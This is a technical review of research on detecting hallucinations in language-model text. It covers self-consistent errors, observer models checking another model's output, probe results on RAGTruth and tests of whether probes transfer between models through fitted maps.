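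In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues came close to measuring the signals separately. They gave a detector the question alone, then the question with the chosen answer letter, and finally the full response. Adding the letter lets the detector use its knowledge of the subject. This raised accuracy by 4 points when the detector had been trained on one model's answers and by 7 points when it had been trained on eight models' answers. The full response raised accuracy further, which they attribute to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". But the responses averaged 198 tokens and often included reasoning, so the detector may also have caught errors in that reasoning.

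Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide real self-knowledge. Two models are either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Llama can predict Qwen's success fairly well just by detecting whether Llama would succeed. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each question, before any answer, with labels for whether the target model answered correctly. They tested the probes only on questions where one of the two models was right and the other wrong.

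On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. On the disagreements, they gave a small advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics. The factual advantage began in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from the model trying to retrieve a particular fact. The advantage also appeared for the larger Qwen3-32B on two of the three factual datasets.

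The advantage is statistically clear but not very useful. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B's own probe beat the best observer by 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers, which was 6.8% of the observer's distance from a perfect score. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the observer and 0.53 for Gemma's own probe, both close to chance. At the best layer the advantage rose to 0.08, but the AUC was still only about 0.56.

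The test is also harsher on observers than ordinary detection would be. A probe that receives only the question depends partly on whether the observer would answer correctly, and on these questions the observer is right exactly when the target model is wrong. This disagreement becomes helpful when the detector also receives the answer. If the generator wrote "1871" and the correct date is 1867, an observer that has learned the correct date is well placed to flag the error. The experiment therefore shows that some private information exists, but not that a generator is the best detector of errors in its finished text.

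### Errors that a model repeats

The uncertainty signal should fail completely when a model is confidently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the clearest cases, which they call self-consistent errors, in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a moderate temperature. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same thing. For example, giving Curie's birth year as 1871 every time would qualify.

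Self-consistent errors don't become rarer as models grow. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the researchers counted errors by Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors left to detect in larger models.

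Detectors, again tested with one label per answer, did much worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The definition almost guarantees this failure, since the researchers selected self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. The drop for a probe on Llama's own hidden states, from 0.92 to 0.79, is more informative, though the probe still did better than chance.

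Different models often make different errors of this kind. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore added a second model, the verifier, which processes the question and the first model's answer. They trained one probe on the generator's hidden states and another on the verifier's, using the generator's answers for both, and combined the two scores:

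$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{generator}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, was tuned on separate validation questions. For Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

In the main experiments the verifier was always larger than the generator, so those gains combine the effect of a second model with the effect of size. A smaller experiment separates them. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, a probe on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUC of 0.825. Probes on two 3B models, used alone, had 0.81, and probes on Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had 0.87. The probe on the model that wrote the answers was therefore about 0.01 better than probes on models less than half its size, and 0.04 or 0.05 worse than probes on models ten times its size. When Qwen2.5-72B was the verifier, the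 best weight was $\lambda = 1$, which ignores the generator's hidden states.

This is the cleanest comparison available, because every probe was trained on the same generator's answers and none used adapters. But it covers only one generator and one dataset, and only the errors on which the generator's uncertainty should be least informative. Even here, the smaller verifiers were useful when combined with the generator's own probe. Adding Llama3.2-3B raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.845, so the two models' hidden states must have contained partly different information.

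*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies the same idea without training a probe, so it needs no labels. It measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model's predictions, and treats high improbability as a sign of error. Like any verifier, this method will miss mistakes that both models make.

Such shared mistakes may be more common than the 9.6% figure suggests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and found that they sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence. The sample is small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant. Models are also more likely to share a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question, which has few options, than to make up the same date in a biography. Still, models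 that learned from the same mistaken web page will probably repeat its error, and a larger observer may have learned it too.

### A smaller observer, tested on spans

None of the comparisons so far both controls for training text and marks spans. Gupta and Buscaldi come closest. Their detectors tag each token as "begin", "inside" or "outside", so if the year in "born in 1871" were hallucinated, the token "18" would be "begin" and "71" would be "inside". Finding the first token of a span, or onset, is the hard part because onsets are rare.

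To choose layers, they average a model's activations over correct tokens and over hallucinated tokens, and keep the five attention blocks and five MLP blocks where the two averages point in the most different directions. They join the outputs of those ten blocks into one long vector per token. Five classifiers then use these vectors:

- The MLP judges each token separately.
- The BiLSTM, a recurrent network, also uses the tokens before and after.
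- The BiLSTM-CRF adds a conditional random field, which scores whole sequences of tags and so discourages impossible ones, such as "inside" straight after "outside".
- The BiLSTM-Attn-CRF adds an attention layer, which can compare distant tokens.
- The BERT-CRF replaces the recurrent network with BERT, an older pretrained language model.

On text by SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, Gemma 2 (2B) was a better detector than SmolLM2 itself. With the BERT-CRF, onset PR-AUC was 0.36 using SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.47 using Gemma's. With the simple MLP, switching to Gemma raised onset F1 from 0.35 to 0.48. It also raised the PR-AUC of another method, based on attention patterns, from 0.37 to 0.41. But Gemma is the more capable model, so these results could reflect its knowledge alone.

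Gupta and Buscaldi therefore ran the reverse test, in which SmolLM2 checked text by the much larger Mistral-7B. The table compares how well SmolLM2 and Mistral's own hidden states detect onsets. PR-AUC covers all thresholds, while F1 scores the tags the classifier assigned.

| Classifier | PR-AUC, Mistral on itself | PR-AUC, SmolLM2 on Mistral | F1, Mistral on itself | F1, SmolLM2 on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
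| MLP | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM-CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| BiLSTM-Attn-CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| BERT-CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The smaller observer's best PR-AUC, 0.242, is slightly above Mistral's best, 0.221. Guessing would score 0.005. Gupta and Buscaldi conclude that self-detection is not the upper limit for finding onsets, but they call the evidence preliminary. It comes from one pair of models and one random seed, with only 57 onsets in the test text. With the MLP and the plain BiLSTM, Mistral's own hidden states did better than the observer's.

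The F1 scores weaken the case further, because SmolLM2 does not lead with any classifier. With the BiLSTM-Attn-CRF, Mistral found about 12 of the 57 onsets (recall 0.21) and SmolLM2 found about 11 (recall 0.19). The choice of layers could also matter more than the choice of model. Replacing SmolLM2's selected layers with a random set raised the MLP's PR-AUC on SmolLM2's own text from 0.33 to 0.38. That is a gain of 0.05, more than twice the 0.02 gap between the two models' best results on Mistral's text, so Mistral may have had a poor set of layers. The two models seem to have done about equally well, which is still surprising given that Mistral has four times as many parameters.

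The type of error may explain this result. The Mistral text comes from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where the generator answers from supplied passages. SmolLM2 could check the answer against those passages, so it would not need as much world knowledge as Mistral has.

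## Does one detector serve many generators when a source document is supplied?

One detector can largely serve many generators when the task is to judge whole responses. An observer with access to the source document can compare each claim with it. In the main test, a probe did about as well on a generator missing from its training data as on one that was included. There is less evidence on whether one detector can locate the unsupported words across generators, and most results come from a single corpus of text by models from 2023.

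With a source document, the observer can check claims against the text instead of relying on stored facts, so its size and the identity of the generator should matter less than they do without one. Extra knowledge can even hurt, because the observer may fail to flag a true claim that the document doesn't support. But it still needs some background knowledge to detect contradictions that are less obvious than a wrong birth year.

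### News summaries and contradictory stories

*A Single Direction of Truth* usually uses one of Google's Gemma 2 models as the observer, with a linear probe at the final full stop. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each of two datasets of news articles with summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. GPT-4.1 mini replaced one sentence of each summary with either a faithful sentence or one containing a made-up detail.

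A third dataset, ContraTales, has 2,000 short stories written by OpenAI's o4-mini in which the last sentence may contradict the first. In one story, Jack has been bald for ten years. In the consistent ending, he visits the barber for scalp oil, and in the contradictory one he goes for a haircut.

The probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum. Its score fell little when the researchers trained it on one news collection and tested it on the other, whereas a classifier based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. On ContraTales the probe scored only 0.75. If half the endings are contradictory, as the paired design suggests, a detector that flagged every ending would score 0.67.

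Larger observers did clearly better in these tests. On CNN/Daily Mail, the very small GPT-2 reached 0.78 and Gemma 2 9B reached 0.98. In a comparison of model sizes on ContraTales, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70 and the 27B model scored 0.84. The word "haircut" doesn't conflict with any particular word in Jack's story, so the observer has to know that bald men rarely need haircuts.

Further training on 1,000 consistent ContraTales endings, without hallucination labels, raised the 9B model's score from 0.75 to 0.89. This could be an easy way to adapt an observer to a new kind of text. However, if any of those endings also appeared in the test data, the gain may come from memorisation.

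The probe seems to detect repetition, in part. When the researchers ran it over a million passages of general text, the lowest-scoring passages consistently repeated something said earlier. They also added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B as it wrote news summaries. At the strongest positive setting, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations. At the strongest negative setting, 35% did, but the repetition rate rose to 84%. Restating the source is a sensible sign of faithfulness and should carry over between generators, but it is less useful for catching a false claim built from the document's own words.

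The paper calls the detector "generator-agnostic", and it works without access to the generator. But a single model wrote all the test sentences for each dataset, and the same model wrote them for both news collections. The experiments therefore show that an observer can check another model's text, but they don't show that one probe works for several generators. The made-up details may also have had a recognisable style, and CH-Wang's group studied this problem with synthetic errors directly.

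### RAGTruth

A test across generators needs natural errors by several models. RAGTruth, the corpus that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, introduced, has 17,790 responses, with six models answering each of 2,965 inputs. The models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They performed three tasks:

- answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages
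- describing a restaurant or nightlife business from a structured record and customer reviews
- summarising a news article

Two people marked the unsupported spans in each response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. They marked 14,289 spans, and 43% of responses contain at least one. That share is by far the highest for the business descriptions, at 69%.

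The labels apply the faithfulness standard strictly. A claim that a restaurant takes credit cards counts as a hallucination if the record doesn't mention cards, and so does answering "no" for a field that the record leaves empty. A detector trained on these labels learns such conventions along with more general signs of an unsupported claim.

### One probe for six generators

The detector in *Grounding Probes* gives one score to a whole response and does not mark spans. An observer processes the source passages, the question and the response in a single pass. The detector averages the observer's hidden states over the response's $T$ tokens, at a layer near the middle of the network, and passes the average to a logistic regression:

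$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_i,\qquad p=\sigma\!\left(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{P}\,\frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\mathbf{s}}+b\right)$$

Subtracting the training mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and dividing each number by its standard deviation in $\mathbf{s}$ puts all the dimensions on the same scale. The matrix $\mathbf{P}$ then reduces the vector from between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer, to 512 principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most. The average leaves out the tokens of the passages and the question because they are the same for faithful and unfaithful responses to the same input.

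The researchers fitted the probe to RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses, counting a response as hallucinated if it contained any marked span. On the 2,700 test responses, the AUC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B.

Averaging over the response beat probing the second-to-last token by at least 0.10 in cross-validation. A single token near the end may be enough to detect one replaced sentence, as in the news tests, but RAGTruth responses average 131 words and an error can appear anywhere in them.

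The next table breaks down the 14B observer's results by generator. It also includes results for LettuceDetect-large, which is a text-only detector trained on RAGTruth's marked spans, and for a blend of the two detectors' scores. The last three columns are response-level AUCs.

| Generator | Responses with hallucinations | Probe | LettuceDetect | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.872 |
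| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.858 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.904 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.857 | 0.826 | 0.896 |
| All responses pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.924 |

The probe works on all six generators, but the pooled AUC of 0.894 overstates how well. Many of the pairs used to compute it match a hallucinated response from Mistral with a correct one from GPT-4. A detector could rank such pairs correctly just by recognising Mistral's style, since Mistral's responses contain hallucinations six times as often. That doesn't help when all the responses come from one generator, so the per-generator average of 0.857 is a better guide for someone checking a single model.

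The probe did worst on the two most accurate generators. This may be chance, because only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test responses contain a hallucination. It could also mean that better models make subtler errors, which would make current models harder to check. A default alarm threshold also works much worse at these low error rates.

### Leaving a generator out of training

All six generators appear in the probe's training data, so the table doesn't show how the probe performs on a new one. The researchers therefore retrained the probe without each generator in turn, using three designs.

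The simplest design compared probes trained with and without a generator's responses, keeping the training set the same size. Leaving out the generator's responses raised the average AUC by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the observer. For individual generators, the change ranged from −0.012 to +0.027.

A weakness of that design is that all six models answered the same inputs. For example, one RAGTruth passage says that the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy, and one response gives 20 to 32 weeks. If GPT-4 is the held-out generator and makes this mistake, the training data may still contain the same mistake from Llama, labelled as an error. The probe could then flag GPT-4's mistake because it matches a training example, without being able to check a new answer against the passage. It could also learn which inputs tend to cause errors, such as business records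 with empty fields.

The second design avoids this by splitting the data by context, so that no evaluation input appears in training. Leaving a generator out then changed the AUC by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for the six individual generators. This design is the closest match to practical use, where both the generator and the documents are new.

The third design corrects for the fact that, at a fixed training size, including one generator's responses means dropping some from the other five. The researchers measured the effect of the swap separately, with that generator's responses still in the training set, and it changed the AUC by only 0.001. After they subtracted this effect, leaving the generator out changed the AUC by +0.001, with a range of −0.011 to +0.013.

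They conclude that an unseen generator lowers AUC by at most about 0.02. This is convincing for generators similar to the six in RAGTruth. But when they left out Llama 2 13B, the training data still included responses from Llama 2 7B and 70B, and when they left out GPT-4, it still included responses from GPT-3.5. Only Mistral had no closely related model in the training data. All six models date from 2023, and the bound may not hold for a 2026 model whose style and errors are different.

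### Observer size and self-checking

The observer's AUC rises by only 0.015 from 3 to 14 billion parameters, which fits the idea that a document reduces the need for stored knowledge. But the comparison depends on how well the researchers control overfitting. With default settings and no reduction to 512 components, the 14B probe ranked its training responses almost perfectly but had a test AUC of only 0.80. The 3B observer had the highest test AUC of the four under these conditions, at 0.85, probably because its shorter hidden states gave the probe fewer weights to overfit. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked as well as the reduction.

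Singh and colleagues also found that performance varied little with observer size, using seven observers from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their best response-level AUCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.814 to 0.837, and a 3B Llama model slightly outscored an 8B one. Their setup makes the observers look more alike than they are, because every detector also used word overlap and the score of a separate hallucination detector. They also cut each training document to 1,200 characters, so even the largest observer could not compare a claim with evidence past that point.

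*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) compares an observer with the generator checking itself, which these studies don't do. It uses a response-level score that needs no training. The score measures how much a model's word predictions change when random documents replace the real ones, and how late in the network its prediction settles. Little change and late settling both suggest that the model is relying on memory instead of the document. On responses by Llama 3 8B, the older Llama 2 7B matched or beat Llama 3 8B itself. The newer and smaller Qwen3-4B also worked well across the generators. These results agree with the token-level tests by Gupta and Buscaldi, where SmolLM2 roughly matched Mistral on Mistral's own text.

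### Probing the observer or asking it

A simpler method is to ask the observer whether the response is supported. *Grounding Probes* tested this with the same four models, asking each whether any part of the response was unsupported and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, each at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. The paper infers that the hidden states contain information missing from the model's answer.

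That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because the probe had 15,090 labelled examples to learn RAGTruth's conventions from, while the question came with none. The researchers also tried only one prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the answers were worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt suited that model badly.

Results from Niu and colleagues suggest that much of the gap comes from the labels. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth's training data to write out the hallucinated spans, and it reached a response-level F1 of 0.787. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without fine-tuning, reached 0.634. The probe on the 14B observer scored 0.763 on the same test set, so a model that answers in words can do as well as a probe if it is trained on the same labels. However, the probe takes much less compute to train.

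### Finding the unsupported words

Locating errors is harder than deciding whether a response contains one. The fine-tuned Llama 2 13B had an F1 of 0.787 for detecting responses with errors but only 0.527 for locating the error spans, measured by character overlap with human annotations. GPT-4 Turbo's span F1 was 0.283.

The blend in the table combines the probe with LettuceDetect, which scores each token. The researchers take LettuceDetect's highest token score as its verdict on the response and compute

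$$s = 0.45\,s_{\text{span}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}}$$

Combining LettuceDetect with the probe raises the AUC on the pooled test set from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.924. The weights were chosen on the test data, but equal weights give almost the same AUC. The two detectors complement each other best on summaries, where LettuceDetect scores 0.746 and the probe 0.838.

The blend helps users decide which responses to check, but it doesn't improve the highlighting within them. If LettuceDetect highlights "Warsaw" when the error is "1871", a high probe score supports flagging the response but leaves the highlight on "Warsaw". Hiding the highlights in responses that the blend rates as safe might remove some false alarms, but the researchers didn't test this.

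The probe could in principle score individual tokens. Every step before the logistic function is linear, so the response's score at that point is the average of the scores its tokens would get separately. But training constrains only the average, so a high score on one word needn't mean that the word is unsupported. Averaging also means that a single wrong date in a long response may barely change the response's score.

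Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, trained an observer-based detector on token labels instead. The observer processes each answer twice, once with the document and once without it. For each token $i$, the detector takes the difference between the two hidden states:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_i=\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{doc}}-\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{no doc}}$$

The document should affect a supported token more than an unsupported one. Relying on this alone would cause false alarms on conclusions drawn from earlier parts of the answer. For example, an answer might quote two revenue figures from a report and then give their difference, which the report never states. The detector therefore also uses the observer's attention weights to compute how much of the document's influence could have reached the token through earlier words, and subtracts it. A small neural network uses both vectors to score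 the token.

On RAGTruth's question-answering responses, the token-level AUC was 0.92 to 0.94 with three observers of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average precision, which is similar to PR-AUC, was 0.55 to 0.59. A more ordinary probe given the same documents and responses scored 0.39 to 0.42, and guessing would score about 0.05.

The last step smooths the scores by assuming that each token has a 99.3% chance of sharing its neighbour's label. With Qwen3-8B this raised average precision from 0.53 to 0.59, so it suits RAGTruth's annotations, but it could make short errors harder to detect. In the earlier Curie example, the two halves of the wrong year scored 0.14 and 0.86. If the surrounding words scored near zero, smoothing would reduce both to below 0.001. A detector meant to catch wrong names and dates would need much weaker smoothing.

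These are the best token-level results so far for an observer given the source document, but the same models generated the training and test responses. At response level, performance drops only slightly on an unseen generator, and it is still unknown whether this also holds at token level.

### Other documents and a newer generator

Without further training, the probes from *Grounding Probes* transferred unevenly to HaluEval, a benchmark that includes many synthetic hallucinations. Their response-level AUC varied across the four observers.

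| HaluEval task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| Summarisation | 0.643–0.704 |

The drop on dialogue is unsurprising, because RAGTruth has none. But the probes also scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's, so changing the dataset lowered scores far more than leaving out a generator did, even when the task was nominally the same. This fits the suggestion by Dubanowska and colleagues that detectors rely partly on cues specific to one dataset.

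The question-answering result is good but should be easy to improve by training on examples from HaluEval. Singh and colleagues included HaluEval in their training data, and even their 0.5-billion-parameter observer reached an AUC of 0.999 on it.

One small test used a more recent generator. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-0.6B as the observer, the model whose internal signals they used to check answers to questions about company financial reports. For each sentence, they measured how closely it matched the parts of the report that the observer attended to, and how much the observer's feed-forward layers, which are thought to store knowledge, changed its word predictions. They trained a classifier on Qwen's answers and combined its sentence verdicts into one for each response. The response-level F1 was 0.747 on Qwen's answers and 0.754 on answers by GPT-4.1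 mini, a much stronger model.

On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the classifier caught 94% of the hallucinated responses, but 37% of the responses it flagged were not hallucinated. GPT-5, asked directly, had a similar F1 (0.769), but it missed a third of the hallucinated responses, and only 8% of the responses it flagged were not hallucinated. The labels came from LettuceDetect, and the researchers kept a response only if at least one of two language models agreed with LettuceDetect's label. The classifier learned from labels made in nearly the same way as the test labels. This gives it an advantage over GPT-5, and some of its apparent successes could come from reproducing LettuceDetect's mistakes.

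## Can a trained probe be applied to another model's hidden states?

A probe performs close to chance when applied directly to another model's hidden states, even if both models' hidden states have the same length. It becomes useful again after researchers fit a map between the two models' hidden states, which requires text that both models have processed but no labels. In the most extensive test of such maps, transferred probes kept at least 81% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the new model. Almost all of this evidence comes from whole answers, so it is unclear how well a span-level probe would transfer.

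### Why copied weights fail

Suppose two models have hidden states of only two numbers each. In model A, the first number is 1 for errors and 0 for correct text, and the second is 1 for biographies and 0 for everything else. Model B has the same two numbers in the opposite order. Both models process the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871."

| Token | Hidden state in A | Hidden state in B | A's probe on A | A's probe on B | A's probe on B, after mapping |
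|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" (true) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "1871" (false) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe trained on A has weights $\mathbf{w}_A = (1, 0)$, so its score (leaving out the bias and the logistic function) is the first number in the hidden state. On B's hidden states, it gives both tokens a score of 1, because the first number in B indicates a biography. B's hidden states separate the two tokens along the second axis, which the probe ignores.

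A map can fix this. Suppose both models also read two unlabelled sentences, with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in B. Regression finds the matrix that predicts A's hidden states from B's:

$$\mathbf{h}_A = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{h}_B, \qquad \mathbf{M} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two numbers, and A's probe then separates the tokens again. The regression used no labels, but it needed text with both correct and incorrect content. If both sentences had been correct, the data would not have shown where B stores the error feature.

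Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, with most features spread over many of them. Unequal lengths are a smaller problem, because a matrix with 4,096 rows and 8,192 columns can map B's 8,192 numbers to A's 4,096. Padding the shorter vector with zeros also lets copied weights fit, but it doesn't align the two models' features.

### Near-chance results with equal lengths

In a pilot study for CHORD, published in October 2026, Deng and colleagues avoided the length problem by choosing three models with hidden states of equal length: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They took up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks, which cover factual questions, conversation, mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. For each model, they trained three detectors, MM, SEP and SAPLMA, on 20% of the examples and tested them on the rest. MM uses the direction between the average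 hidden states of true and false answers, SEP is a linear probe from research on semantic entropy, and SAPLMA is a small neural network. Each detector gives a single score to a whole answer.

Each detector worked well on its own model but performed near chance on the other two. In another experiment on five pairs of models, a small neural network trained on one model's hidden states had an AUC of 0.47 to 0.52 on the other model's.

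These failures don't contradict the success of observers, because an observer's probe is always applied to hidden states from the model it was trained on. The pilot applied a probe trained on Llama's hidden states to Qwen's.

Deng's group also ran a control that kept the model the same and changed the benchmark, training on six benchmarks and testing on the seventh. Ordinary detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68, which is mediocre but clearly better than the 0.50 to 0.52 they averaged on an unseen model family. Unfamiliar hidden states therefore seem to hurt detection more than unfamiliar tasks do, although the two experiments used different training data.

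### Carrying a probe through a fitted map

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried the remedy from the two-number example on three real models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia through each model and took the hidden state of the last token, a little under halfway up the network. For each ordered pair of models, they then fitted an affine map, meaning a matrix plus a constant vector. Replacing A's hidden state with its prediction from B's gives the carried probe:

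$$\mathbf{w}_A^\top \mathbf{h}_A \;\approx\; \mathbf{w}_A^\top(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{b}) \;=\; (\mathbf{M}^\top\mathbf{w}_A)^\top \mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{w}_A^\top\mathbf{b}$$

The new weights for B are $\mathbf{M}^\top\mathbf{w}_A$. The last term is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect AUC.

$\mathbf{M}$ maps from B to A, even though the probe moves from A to B. When Sadeghi and Becker instead fitted a map from A to B and applied it to the probe's weights as if they were a hidden state, truthfulness probes carried into Gemma kept only 10% of their above-chance AUC.

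The labelled data came from TruthfulQA, which supplies true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes fitted on each model's own hidden states had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97. Carried probes kept between 81% (Llama to Qwen) and 91% (Gemma to Llama) of the AUC above chance, which implies AUCs of roughly 0.87 to 0.92. This is far better than the near-chance results for copied weights, but the percentages understate the loss, because a carried probe puts 8 to 13 in every 100 true-false pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 4 for a model's own probe.

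The maps explained only 13% to 26% of the variation in the target's hidden states on the TruthfulQA answers, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text. But a probe depends on a single direction, which the maps evidently preserved even though they lost much else. A simpler map that could only rotate or reflect the space transferred the truthfulness probes about equally well, so for this one feature, the models seem to differ mostly in the orientation of their axes.

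*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that affine maps between models work only in the last one or two layers, and that success depends on compatible tokenizers and the size of the source model. But the paper uses the mapped hidden states for tasks more demanding than probing, including generating text, where errors in many directions matter. A map that is too inaccurate for those tasks can still be accurate enough for a probe.

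Sadeghi and Becker also transferred a probe that predicts whether a model can answer a question. They labelled each question from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, by whether any of the model's six attempts was correct. The transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUC. However, the probe scores the question before the model has written anything, and most of its positive examples were questions that the model declined to answer, so it is closer to predicting "I don't know" than to detecting false statements.

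The TruthfulQA test provides limited evidence about hallucination. None of the three models wrote the answers, so the test doesn't involve any model's own mistakes. The answers are also short and target well-known misconceptions, which may be much easier to recognise than a wrong date in an obscure biography.

In most cases, it is simpler to reuse the labels by having the target model read the same labelled answers and training a new probe on its hidden states. The target's own probe, trained this way, had an AUC of 0.96 or more and did better than any carried probe. Fitting a map makes more sense when a developer has released a probe but not its training text, perhaps because the text contains patient records, or when someone wants to carry many probes through one map.

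Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that one layer of the source corresponds to one layer of the target. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, introduced MATCHA, which learns the correspondence. For each target layer $\ell$ it computes a weighted average of all the source layers, with weights that depend on the input:

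$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_\ell=\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\,\mathbf{x}_j,\qquad \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}=1$$

A single projection, shared by all layers, then converts the result to the target's hidden space, and a small neural network refines it. Across 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each target layer typically used a group of neighbouring source layers. The match was worse when each target layer could use only one source layer. MATCHA transferred a hallucination probe better than every other mapping method tested. Learning the maps took about 1,000 training conversations, again without hallucination labels.

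Probes may transfer more easily between closely related models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used an affine map to transfer ordinary text-classification probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports successful transfer between base models and distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs.

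### How CHORD works

CHORD is meant for the harder case where the detector's developers have no data from the target model. It learns from several source models and relies on relations between hidden states more than on the hidden states themselves. The two-number example suggests why this might help. The distance between the hidden states for "Warsaw" and "1871" is 1 in both models, because swapping the axes doesn't change distances.

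CHORD first gives all hidden states a common length by inserting zeros at intervals in each vector. If the common length is 6, for example, $(a, b, c, d)$ becomes $(a, b, 0, c, d, 0)$. CHORD then takes the padded vectors from a fixed number of layers and answer tokens and cuts each into equal blocks. Each block becomes a node in a graph, so 5 layers, 7 tokens and 8 blocks per vector would give 280 nodes.

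Every pair of nodes has an edge, a small vector computed from how far apart the two nodes are in layer, token and block, and from how similar their contents are. A relation-aware attention network uses the edges to set how much each node draws from every other node. A pooling step then combines all the nodes into one vector, and a small network uses that vector to compute the probability that the answer is truthful.

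Training also simulates transfer to a new model. Each step holds out one source model, tries an update on the others, and favours updates that also improve detection on the held-out model. Ordinary training would reinforce any pattern that helped detection on the source models, including patterns specific to one of them.

### Do relations carry over better?

Before building the full detector, Deng and colleagues tested simpler versions of these relational features with fixed formulas for the edges. For each of 5,000 question-answer pairs, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each of two models. With raw hidden states, the two lists shared 3% to 11% of their members. With features built from relations between tokens, they shared 17% to 30%. Random lists would share 0.2%.

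A detector trained on one model's token features had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.67 on another model, and one trained on features that combined layers, tokens and blocks had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.73. Perplexity and semantic entropy, which need no training, scored about 0.63 and 0.75 respectively.

It isn't obvious why the token features transfer. They are weighted averages of hidden states, and although relations set the weights, the averages are still in each model's own coordinates. In the two-number example, averaging would not move B's error feature from the second position to the first. The detector may rely on something coarser, such as the overall size of the hidden states. The neighbour lists are also hard to interpret. Each list depends only on similarities within one model, so rotating that model's axes wouldn't change it. The low overlap for raw hidden states must therefore have another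 cause, possibly that each model wrote its own answers.

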